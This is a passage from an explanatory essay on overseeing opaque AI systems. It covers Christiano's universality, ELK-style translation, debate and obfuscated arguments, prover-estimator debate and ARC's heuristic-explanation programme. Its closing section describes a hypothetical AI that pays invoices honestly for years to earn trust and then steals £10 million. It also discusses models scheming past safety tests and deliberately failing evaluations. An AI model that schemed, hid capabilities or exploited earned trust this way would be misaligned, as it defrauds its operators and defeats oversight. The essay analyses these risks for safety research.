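O(*s*) is the recording that a person would expect from *s*, and O′(*s*′) is the recording in the simulation. As long as the recording is good evidence of what is in the room, the two bridges give much the same answers. Suppose somebody hacks the camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. The simulation contains the tampering but no cat. Under *c* the overseer concludes that the room is empty and the camera is hacked, while under *c*\* it concludes that there is a cat. If all the facts it used to test its bridges came from that camera,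 it can't use them to choose between the two. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a similar pair called the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". In its example, the hacked camera shows a diamond that thieves have already taken.

The wrong bridge, *c*\*, may also be simpler than *c*. It needs only a person's ordinary picture of the world and an account of what cameras record, whereas *c* has to specify how atoms make up cats, trees and everything else that people talk about. A preference for short hypotheses could therefore lead the overseer to choose *c*\*. Christiano thought this was a real problem but called his argument for it "kind of shaky".

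Christiano considered testing bridges for sudden jumps. Suppose the hack changes slightly, so that a flaw appears in the fake picture. The description under *c* barely changes, since the camera was hacked before and still is, but under *c*\* it flips from "there is a cat" to "somebody has hacked the camera". An overseer could prefer bridges that don't jump, but it would need to know which states of the simulation are close to one another, and he couldn't see how to define that without relying on the wrong bridge again. Another option is to collect more observations, with instruments so varied that working out what a person would conclude from them takes more bits than translating directly. He suspected that this would give the right bridge only a modest advantage unless fooling the instruments became impossible.

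Even the right bridge discards information, so it matters when the overseer translates. Suppose the simulation includes bacteria in Alice's lungs, and the overseer's language has the word "sick" but no word for bacteria. If the overseer translates today's state and then reasons forward, it starts from "Alice is well" and has no reason to expect an illness. If it runs the simulation to next week and then translates, it finds that Alice is sick.

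Christiano at first expected such losses to be a severe problem but later thought they were probably tolerable, though he wasn't confident. He reasons that events people can't understand are dangerous only if they have consequences people do understand. He imagines tiny machines that nudge seemingly random events in people's brains so that those people eventually choose to make more paperclips. Each event looks like noise to a human, but together the events make paperclip production more likely. An overseer can recognise that tendency without any concept of the machines, but it needs access to the system's knowledge of where the events are leading.

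### A matrix without labels

A simulation follows physical laws that people already study. To illustrate more foreign reasoning, Christiano invented a program that makes forecasts, such as whether the stock market will rise today, by filling in a square table of numbers and outputting one of them.

The rows and columns stand for statements X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, where X(0) is the one to forecast. Each X is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The entry in row *i* and column *j*, written A(*i*, *j*), stands for E[X(*i*)X(*j*)], the probability that both statements are true. The program doesn't know these probabilities, but it requires its entries to obey rules that real probabilities would obey:

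- When the context establishes X(*i*), the entry A(*i*, *j*) has to equal A(*j*, *j*), since the two statements are then both true exactly when X(*j*) is.
- When two statements X(*i*) and X(*j*) between them guarantee a third, X(*k*), the entry A(*i*, *j*) can't be larger than A(*i*, *k*).
- Whatever numbers *a*, *b* and so on multiply the statements, the expected square E[(*a*X(1) + *b*X(2) + …)²] can't fall below zero, because a square is never negative. Mathematicians call a matrix with this property positive semidefinite.

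Many matrices obey the rules. The program picks the one whose determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries, has the largest logarithm. It then outputs A(0, 0).

For example, suppose a clinic has a test that is never positive for an uninfected patient but sometimes misses an infection. Let X(0) be "the test will be positive", X(1) "the patient has a cough" and X(2) "the patient has the infection". The patient has a cough, so X(1) is true. A positive test implies an infection, so X(0) implies X(2). Let *p* be the probability of X(0) and *q* the probability of X(2).

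| | X(0) | X(1) | X(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X(0)** | *p* | *p* | *p* |
| **X(1)** | *p* | 1 | *q* |
| **X(2)** | *p* | *q* | *q* |

The entries for X(1) follow from the rule about known truths. The entry for X(0) with X(2) is *p*, because a positive test and an infection occur together exactly as often as a positive test does. The rule about squares also means that *q* can't be below *p*, since E[(X(2) − X(0))²] = *q* − 2*p* + *p* = *q* − *p*.

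Expanding along the top row gives the determinant:

*p*(*q* − *q*²) − *p*(*pq* − *pq*) + *p*(*pq* − *p*) = *p*(1 − *q*)(*q* − *p*)

Each factor is the probability of one possible case. The patient tests positive with probability *p*, has an infection that the test misses with probability *q* − *p*, and has no infection with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities add up to 1, and the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each probability is 1/3, which means *p* = 1/3 and *q* = 2/3, and the program outputs 1/3.

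The clinic records test results, so it can check *p*, but nobody checks *q*. If a third of such patients test positive, the program has a good record. That record would be the same if only a third of the patients had the infection and the test caught every case, or if all of them had it and the test missed two in three. The overseer has to find out what the unchecked implication of 2/3 refers to before it can decide whether to believe it.

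### What the numbers refer to

Nothing in the program ties the last row to infections. The row could equally stand for any other statement that follows from a positive test. For example, if the clinic offers antibiotics to everyone who tests positive, the row could stand for "the clinic will offer her antibiotics", and the same 2/3 would then be a claim about prescriptions.

Three statements are too few to decide between these readings, but a wrong reading of a matrix with thousands of rows would usually conflict with some of them. Suppose the program imposes 1,000 constraints that each take 20 bits to write out. An overseer who doesn't know what the rows mean needs 20,000 bits to list them. If the overseer finds a reading under which all 1,000 follow from medical facts it already accepts, it no longer needs the list. A Bayesian who favours short explanations will prefer the reading if it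 takes fewer than 20,000 bits to describe. Christiano hoped this would happen exactly when people would, on reflection, agree that the matrix captures reality.

The method depends on the program obeying constraints that have a meaning in the world, and obeying them may take a lot of computation. ARC later worked on a related problem, estimating the missing entries of a partly known matrix, and offered prizes for a fast method that would keep the result positive semidefinite. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, nobody fully solved it. ARC now expects a practical estimator to satisfy the rule about squares only for particular combinations that somebody has checked. A program that took similar shortcuts would give an overseer less information about what the rows mean.

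### Whether to believe the rest of the matrix

Even with the right reading, the overseer has to decide about the 2/3. Christiano describes two explanations that a Bayesian might reach, here called procedural and worldly. In the procedural explanation, applying these constraints and maximising the determinant produces a matrix that happens to make good predictions. In the worldly explanation, matrices with large determinants describe the real situation.

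An overseer that accepts the worldly explanation should put the chance of infection near 2/3. If it accepts only the procedural explanation, it has reason to trust the matrix's forecast of the test but no particular reason to trust anything else in the matrix.

Christiano hopes that the worldly explanation will turn out to be simpler, because the single claim that the matrix describes real patients would explain both why the program's constraints match what people know about tests and infections and why the forecasts are right. The procedural explanation needs a separate claim for each. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative". He had no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that could be applied to this setting, and relied on his sense of what a reasonable Bayesian would do. He also allowed that the overseer might stay unsure and only partly believe the other entries.

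The advantage could be small. Once the overseer has included the reading, the procedural explanation needs only one short further claim, that the forecasts come out right. If that claim makes it five bits longer than the other explanation, it still has a probability of about 3%. More test results won't lower that probability, because both explanations predict the same results.

Christiano's later bit counts support the same conclusion. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he supposes that a model of the world takes a trillion bits, a translation from it into natural language takes 10,000, and a shortcut that predicts what people would say takes 1,000. On its own, the shortcut is 9,000 bits shorter than the translation. But the world model has to describe people, and people mostly use words correctly, so somebody who has the translation can use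 it to rule out nearly all the wrong descriptions of people. This saves up to 10,000 bits. Writing down both the translation and the shortcut takes 11,000 bits, so even with the translation doing two jobs, the total at best equals that of the shortcut alone. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up done with Christiano, identifies numerous problems with the proposal and offers fixes for only some of them.

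The worldly explanation can also be false when the forecasts are good. In a variant of the clinic example, X(0) is "the patient has the infection", X(2) is "she is allergic to penicillin" and X(3) is "she needs the second-choice drug". Patients who are both infected and allergic need that drug, so X(0) and X(2) together imply X(3). X(1) is still known to be true, and nothing else is known. Under only the rules listed above, the determinant is largest when each of the three statements has probability 1/2 and each pair has probability 1/4.

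The harmless-looking numbers in this matrix imply that every patient who is neither infected nor allergic needs the drug. A quarter of patients are both infected and allergic, and all of them need the drug. No other infected or allergic patient needs it. Half of all patients need the drug, so the remaining quarter must be patients who are neither infected nor allergic. Only a quarter of patients are neither, so all of them must need it.

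If half of such patients are infected, the program will still have a good record on X(0). The overseer should reject what the rows imply about healthy patients, even though it has read them correctly. It can do this because it knows some medicine and can work through the logic. With thousands of rows, similar absurdities would be much harder to find.

Christiano had studied a similar matrix before, in a report on how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to logical statements. According to *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was a research associate, the difficulty was to relax the demand for logical consistency without losing useful inferences. *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions* examines one way of updating such a matrix on new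 information, which treats the true-or-false statements as if they could take any numerical value. For example, three statements might each have probability 1/3, with any two almost never true together. If the reasoner then learns that two of them are true, this method gives the third a probability of about −1, because it requires the three values to add up to 1. An overseer would spot a negative probability at once. The error about healthy patients is more dangerous because every number in the matrix looks like an ordinary probability.

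### Methods that a system designs for itself

Programmers often trust code they have hardly tested because they know why it should work. Similarly, a trained system might begin with strategies that did well in training, then reason its way to new ones and adopt them with little or no testing. Christiano considers a process *f* inside C that designs a new reasoning process *g*. Since *g* has no track record, the overseer can't infer from past success that it works.

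A program that has planned a delivery firm's routes for years might find in its data that the roads around a stadium jam after football matches, and write a new routine that sends vans another way on match days. People who trust the program have some reason to trust the routine on its first day, because the program designed it and predicts that it will work.

An overseer that dominates the planner's beliefs has the planner's information about the stadium and the traffic, so it also knows why the routine should work. It can then consider what the routine's behaviour implies, for instance that there is a match on any Tuesday when the routine avoids the stadium. In Christiano's account, understanding *g* is the same problem as before, except that the overseer now starts with all the information *f* had. If its method didn't depend on the details of its starting knowledge, it can probably dominate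 *g* too.

This argument also has gaps. Years of punctual deliveries are evidence that the planner chooses good routes, but they may be poor evidence that it can judge new methods. Small risks also add up when each process designs the next, as they do over many rounds of amplification.

The reasons can't generally take the form of a proof either. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces Christiano's work on an obstacle that follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, a mathematical system can only prove that weaker systems are sound. If *g* relies on as much mathematics as *f*, then *f* can't prove that everything *g* proves is true. Its confidence in *g* has to come partly from something other than proof, such as experience with similar methods, and the overseer then has to judge that experience too.

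Christiano was still "tentatively optimistic" about systems that design other systems, but "much more worried" about opaque computations that "just work". When *f* designs *g* for a reason, *f* knows that reason, so an overseer that dominates *f* will know it too. A search that tries programs and keeps the successful ones doesn't produce such a reason for the overseer to learn. This leaves open whether an explanation exists and how long it would be. The overseer has to come up with its own interpretation of the program and decide how far to believe it, and more data can't improve the grounds for that decision.

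His optimism about *g* also assumes that the overseer already dominates *f*. If a search over programs produced the delivery planner, the planner is itself a method that just works. Its beliefs about the stadium may be spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the overseer would have to find out which of them represent traffic before it could learn why the new routine avoids the stadium.

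## Whether every heuristic that works has a usable explanation

The overseer's task would be much easier if the delivery planner came with an explanation of why it works. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who wrote a guide to universality, thinks the overseer needs one. On his reading, a heuristic that works must work for some reason, and an observer can ascribe that reason to the computation as a belief. An overseer that matches all such beliefs therefore understands how the heuristic works and could use the same strategy with equally good results. Shimi pointed out that this depends on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. He believes the conjecture but did not argue for it.

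Christiano doesn't assume that every heuristic that works has a usable explanation. In *Towards formalizing universality* he discusses a program that makes forecasts by filling in a matrix. He chose this example partly because there is a kind of mathematical argument that the matrix should be accurate. He still doubts that an overseer could use the argument, because finding it is an additional problem, perhaps much harder than finding the program, and a version that people can follow may be much longer than the program. He also doesn't expect every good strategy to have a clean argument in its favour. Even the matrix program's success would be largely an empirical fact, and simple theorems would explain little of it.

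An explanation can be short and easy to check but very hard to find. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, using a test that doesn't produce any factors. Frank Nelson Cole didn't find the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, until 1903, though anybody can multiply them by hand in an afternoon. If an explanation is hard to find, the overseer needs a better search. If it is very long, the overseer needs a way to avoid reading all of it. If there is no explanation, the overseer has only the program's track record and its own interpretation of what the program computes.

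The step from reasons to beliefs in Shimi's inference is also weak. The linear regression on house prices implied only a belief about what a square metre costs. Linear regression works well partly because of the Gauss–Markov theorem, which shows that no other unbiased linear method is more precise under certain assumptions about the errors. The regression does not represent that theorem, so an overseer could match all of the regression's beliefs without having heard of the theorem. Christiano similarly thinks that a human judge could appear universal without having the argument for the matrix program.

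### What reverse engineering might cost

Even if every heuristic has an explanation, an overseer has limited resources for finding it. Christiano assumed that if HCH with a budget of *N* could simulate a computation, HCH with a budget of *kN* would dominate it, for some constant *k*. Wei Dai, commenting on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, thought the required budget could easily grow faster than linearly with *N*, and perhaps faster than any fixed power of *N*. The overseer may have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory to make sense of it. To understand the prover that thinks like Ramanujan, the overseer might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and then have to recognise that the prover approximates that theory when deciding which proofs to try.

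Suppose a computation takes 1,000 steps. If its overseer needs *k* times as many steps and *k* is 10, the overseer needs 10,000, but if it needs the square of that number, it needs a million. The gap widens quickly if somebody also wants to oversee the overseer, and Christiano hoped that this second overseer would not need to be much larger than the first. With three levels of oversight, multiplying by 10 at each level gives a million steps, while squaring at each level gives 10²⁴.

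Christiano answered Dai that the overseer needs only the facts a system knows. This removes part of this burden, but the search for a bridging hypothesis remains.

Under the weaker rule from the same thread, the overseer rejects whatever it can't understand within *kN* steps. Safety then doesn't depend on Shimi's conjecture, because the overseer rejects any heuristic that has no explanation. But it would also have to reject the image classifier, however many images the classifier had labeled correctly. The losses may be large, because a program that outperforms human methods is probably more likely than most to work in a way people can't explain.

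The rule also depends on the overseer recognising when it has understood something. A system might behave well until somebody publishes the factors of a huge number. An overseer could explain nearly everything this system does, miss the one line that checks for the factors, and conclude that its explanation was complete.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate seemed to offer a way to use explanations that are too long to read. If an argument has about a billion steps, the debaters can divide it in half, pick the half they disagree about, and repeat. After 30 rounds they reach a single step, which the judge can check. The judge never sees most of the argument, but trusts the dishonest debater's opponent to pick the half that contains the flaw each time.

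In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this plan, which they noticed while testing debate with people. A dishonest debater can often build a very long argument that both debaters know is wrong, but neither can find the error. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments. A few bad steps are enough to make the conclusion wrong, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

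The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The honest debater claims that it has prime factors smaller than itself, runs a primality test that shows this, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without factoring RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the proof of the primality test contains an error somewhere.

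Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is evidence for the proof. But for the physics questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

The method starts with any answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats this with more claims. If the answer is wrong, about ten of the first 20 claims will be false. With ten substantial falsehoods to build on, the debater can defend almost anything, even without knowing which claims are false.

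Spot checks don't help much. If one of a million steps is wrong, checking 1,000 at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 clean checks only support the conclusion that at most 0.3% of the steps are wrong, which would allow 3,000 errors in the million. Long honest arguments have a related weakness. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps and a judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the judge should be only about 37% sure that the whole argument is sound.

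An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts learned over years, while an argument that a layperson can follow takes a very different and much longer route. The expert's instincts may then be no help in finding an error in the layperson's version. Barnes and Christiano expect the same of AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be far too long to produce in a form a person can judge. If the first form takes a million steps and the second takes the square of that, a system writing one step per second would need about 32,000 years to produce the second.

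An explanation in human terms can therefore exist and still be unusable, even by the system that knows the answer. Earlier mathematical results on debate missed this because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano came to think that, with realistic debaters, a judge could trust an argument if it was small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contained many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have neither kind of argument to support them. In such cases, they wrote, overseers may need grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data, or a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws.

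### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced a debate protocol based on robust arguments. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true and never has to find a flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
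2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for all combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination from those probabilities, and a fixed rule works out what it implies about the original question.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and the probability the estimator gave it.
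6. In the final round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In each round, the prover receives a reward for spotting an error or inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities:

reward = weight × direction × (outcome − estimate)

The prover's direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The outcome is 1 if the draw, or the human, supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

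Suppose a prover claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two huge primes. The prover divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to pick the right range, and it can only guess. If the prover divides each chosen range into ten again, the opponent has a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the factor over five rounds.

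The estimator has a much easier task. It runs a fast primality test, which shows that the number isn't prime, and gives "prime" a probability near zero. It then reports that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. These answers are consistent. If the prover picks a range at random and objects that 90% is too low, it would gain 0.1 from a direct check nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Objecting that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover can average more than zero only if it has more information than the estimator about where the factor is, and it doesn't.

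Two theorems generalise this example. The soundness theorem is about dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to roughly the level justified by its rate of correct answers, even if the prover's subclaims are too hard for anyone to settle. The estimator needs only a limited amount of extra computation. The proof constructs it from the prover, adjusting the probabilities until the prover can't, on average, distinguish them from the truth.

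Under the completeness theorem, an honest prover wins if two assumptions hold. First, the prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that its breakdown could produce. Second, the breakdown must be stable with parameter ρ, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer, the conclusion drawn from them has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The honest prover then earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown, whatever the estimator does. Rewards grow from round to round, so when a dishonest estimator is finally checked against human judgement, the prover gains more than it lost earlier.

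For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies found that a drug works. A critic has to overturn 100 of the 400 to produce a tie. If the critic picks them at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right is less stable. A 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the argument fails, so ρ is 10. Arguments with more steps are even less stable.

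The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one subclaim is given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

The bounds on the estimator's work are still very large. They include a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is about 134 million for nine subclaims. The 600 studies therefore could not all be subclaims in a single round, and the prover would have to arrange them in a tree of small groups. The estimator must also be accurate enough to keep a dishonest prover's winnings well below 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this limit is about one in four million, and the work grows with the square of its inverse, which is more than 17 trillion. These are upper bounds, and an estimator produced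 by ordinary training might need far less work. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* claims a saving over checking the complete argument only for very stable breakdowns, in which ρ is much smaller than *q*.

The protocol rejects a true answer if every argument for it is unstable. This is milder than rejecting everything the overseer can't understand, because the overseer rejects only answers that lack a sufficiently robust argument. The assumption that the prover can answer every subclaim is just as important for opaque heuristics. A system that knows an answer through a heuristic may be no better than anyone else at judging the steps of a human argument for it, so it may lose even when it is telling the truth.

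Elizabeth Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments, because a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she did not think the protocol handled their original examples. The protocol might be enough if most of what AI systems know has a compact and stable argument behind it, and Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters would know where any flaw was, as mathematicians probably would with a proof about primality tests.

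A model may know things for which no argument in human terms exists. Christiano's example is a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation. Its knowledge of what a word means may come from a faint pattern across millions of sentences, and no single sentence would persuade a judge of that meaning.

### How much an explanation shortens a proof

Researchers have measured how useful an explanation is for very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest number in a list of four. They wanted to prove that each network was right at least a certain fraction of the time. One way is to run the network on every possible list. Each of the four numbers can take 64 values, so there are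 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists.

Someone who understands how the network picks the largest number in a list can group the lists that it treats alike. If three numbers are enough to describe the worst case in each group, the proof has to cover only 64³, or 262,144, cases. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of how it works gave tighter guarantees. This kind of understanding measurably reduces the number of cases an overseer has to check.

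They also found an obstacle that matters for larger networks. Any account of a network leaves small errors at each layer, with no structure that anybody can describe. A proof has to assume that these errors all push in the worst direction. If 10,000 errors are each +0.1 or −0.1, the worst case is a total error of 1,000. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical total is about 10. The proof can't use the smaller figure without proving that the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short proof of that.

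### Explanations written for an algorithm

Christiano's organisation, ARC, proposes assuming independence unless someone points out a reason not to. An estimate derived this way is called a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it is based on the structure of the problem, but a new consideration can overturn it.

For example, near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime. If we treat whether *n* is prime and whether *n* + 2 is prime as independent, we expect about 6,200 pairs of primes below a million that differ by two. The real count is 8,169. The same argument gives almost the same estimate for primes that differ by one, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Once we account for this, the estimate drops to the right answer. Parity also partly explains why the first estimate was too low, since *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd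 or both even.

ARC thinks this is typical. Its no-coincidence principle is that whenever something happens that a simple heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. In 2025 ARC gave a formal version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without losing information. It concerns circuits that act on 3*n* bits and never turn an input ending in *n* zeros into an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,000 cases, and the chance of finding none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that there is a single fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short piece of advice for every circuit with this property, but accepts no advice at all for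 99% of random circuits.

This conjecture is close to a precise version of Shimi's, but differs in three important ways. The advice has to satisfy a program, not a person. It has to exist, but may be hard to find. And this conjecture covers only astronomically unlikely behaviour, so a heuristic that is right slightly more often than chance might have no such explanation.

For neural networks, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explicitly gives up on human understanding. ARC expects a network's structure to be too complex for people to understand in full. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, because it is meant to help an algorithm estimate how the network behaves on average. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions hold, each has a one in a million chance, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The algorithm can measure the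 three chances separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the alarm's chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that an algorithm of this kind can always do at least as well as random testing. For every network there should be an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description, such that an estimator using it satisfies two conditions:

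time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

Averaging the network's outputs over 1/ε² random inputs achieves the same, which for ε = 0.01 means 10,000 inputs. An explanation could trivially satisfy these conditions by containing the answer, so the full version requires the estimator to answer a large family of questions about the network using a single explanation.

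The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a heuristic argument suggests that its average output is zero, and the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has no reason to treat the inputs it tried as evidence about the others. It would change its answer to 1 only if it received an explanation of why the output is always 1.

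This is almost the opposite of trusting a track record. Mike Winer of ARC, writing in a personal capacity, defends it by noting that training heavily optimises a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nobody optimised nature in this way, so he is content to use samples to estimate how often users ask for help with homework. He wants to rule out only the inference that a model will behave well in general because it has behaved well so far.

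ARC also addresses the case in which no explanation exists. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten, for no reason other than chance. The explanation is only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator then tries all 1,024 settings. So an explanation doesn't have to account for everything, as long as working out the rest takes little enough computation.

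### What ARC has shown, and the problem of scrambled programs

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The weights were random, so the networks had learned nothing. The task was to use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

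Wu and colleagues' method starts from a description of how the inputs vary and works out how the values in the first layer vary, then the second, and so on, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks averages and overall spread. More accurate versions use quantities called cumulants to track how values vary together in pairs, threes or larger groups. For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional only to *n*/ε², so doubling the width of the layers doubles its advantage over sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a fairly small error and polynomial activation functions.

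In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, Wu and colleagues' methods beat sampling across budgets spanning a factor of ten million, in some cases by more than 100 times. The advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. This is promising for an overseer who would otherwise need three million clean tests to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train one network to copy another in a simple setting, without drawing any samples.

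The method gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, up to a constant, its relative squared error is at most (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the number of units per layer, and *K* is the largest group of values it tracks. With *K* = 3 and 256 units per layer, this bound is about 1 in 262,000 for four layers and 1 in 64 for 64 layers.

A more basic limitation is that random weights contain no heuristics. These results show that an algorithm can predict a network with no learned structure, but the hard part of ARC's plan is to describe the structure that training adds. ARC has also worked on trained two-layer networks, and in 2026 it launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates, again for random networks. Winer wrote that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand",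 referring to problems that involve identifying structure and feeding it to an estimator. He would consider it "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one.

Cryptography gives a reason to think that an overseer may need more than the finished network to explain its heuristics. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, reverse engineering would be hopeless, and Dai's fear that the work required would grow faster than any polynomial would be justified. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, but an overseer who wants a guarantee can't assume that it never does.

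ARC's answer is to follow training from the beginning and record each piece of structure as it appears. In this version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the explanation, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If that constant is one, explaining the network takes as long as training it. This would directly answer Dai's worry that the time needed for explanation might grow much faster than the time needed for training. It also fits Christiano's advice to oversee the process that produced a program, not just the program. This version is still a conjecture, and the results on random networks don't test it because those networks aren't trained.

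If the plan succeeds, an overseer could use a method that people understand to get a reliable failure rate for a network that nobody understands. Similarly, the programmer of the automated mathematician trusts its theorems because the proof checker verifies them. But the method would give the overseer only the failure rate, not the facts the network has learned. The rate would also count only what some detector classifies as a catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that a network smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it.

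## When a system may not reveal what it knows

Christiano acknowledges that his Bayesian argument for trusting an opaque process fails if the process tells the truth to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Such a process chooses when to be wrong and can wait until nobody can undo the damage, whereas an ordinary flawed heuristic errs wherever its flaw affects the answer, which may never be in an important case.

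Suppose a company has an AI system pay its invoices. The system has a goal of its own that requires a large sum of money, and it can work out that one false payment now would get it removed from the job. So it pays every invoice correctly for three years, and the company gradually raises the largest payment the system can approve alone from £1,000 to £10 million. Then the system sends £10 million to an account it controls. The company raised the limit because of the clean record, so the record helped to make the theft possible.

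More clean payments would not have exposed the system, because an honest system would also have paid every invoice correctly while the limit was low. The record therefore doesn't change the odds between the two. Nor does it change the odds between a system that is right everywhere and one that is right where somebody checks. Tests do catch scheming systems that are careless. If a scheming system gives itself away in one test out of 1,000, then 5,000 clean tests reduce the odds of such a system by a factor of about 150, but they don't change the odds of a system that never gives itself away.

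*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) cites studies in which current models showed early signs of being able to scheme, meaning to use deception to get past safety tests and controls. It also cites a study in which modern training did not eliminate scheming.

### Tests that a system can recognise

*When can we trust model evaluations?* classifies tests by what they assume. The post separates tests of capability, which measure whether a system could do something if it tried, from tests of alignment, which measure whether it would try. In the simplest kind of test, people give the system some tasks and look at what it does. A system that knows it's being tested can give whatever answers lead the tester to the conclusion the system prefers, and the test doesn't correct for this. So an overseer can rely on these tests only if it has some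 other reason to think that the system isn't gaming them, and running more of them can't provide that reason.

Training a system on the task before the test makes an ability harder to hide. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could learn enough biology to help build a weapon. They randomly split a set of multiple-choice questions into two parts, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If the model deliberately answers wrongly, training pushes it towards the right answers. To resist, it would have to control how training changes it. According to *When can we trust model evaluations?*, this is very difficult until systems are far beyond human ability, unless people let them edit their own weights or keep notes between sessions.

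Training by reward is easier to defeat. If testers reward a model each time it sets up computers and trains another model on them, a model that deliberately fails every attempt gives them nothing to reward and may look incapable. Testers can add human demonstrations, but they often use rewards because people can't demonstrate the task.

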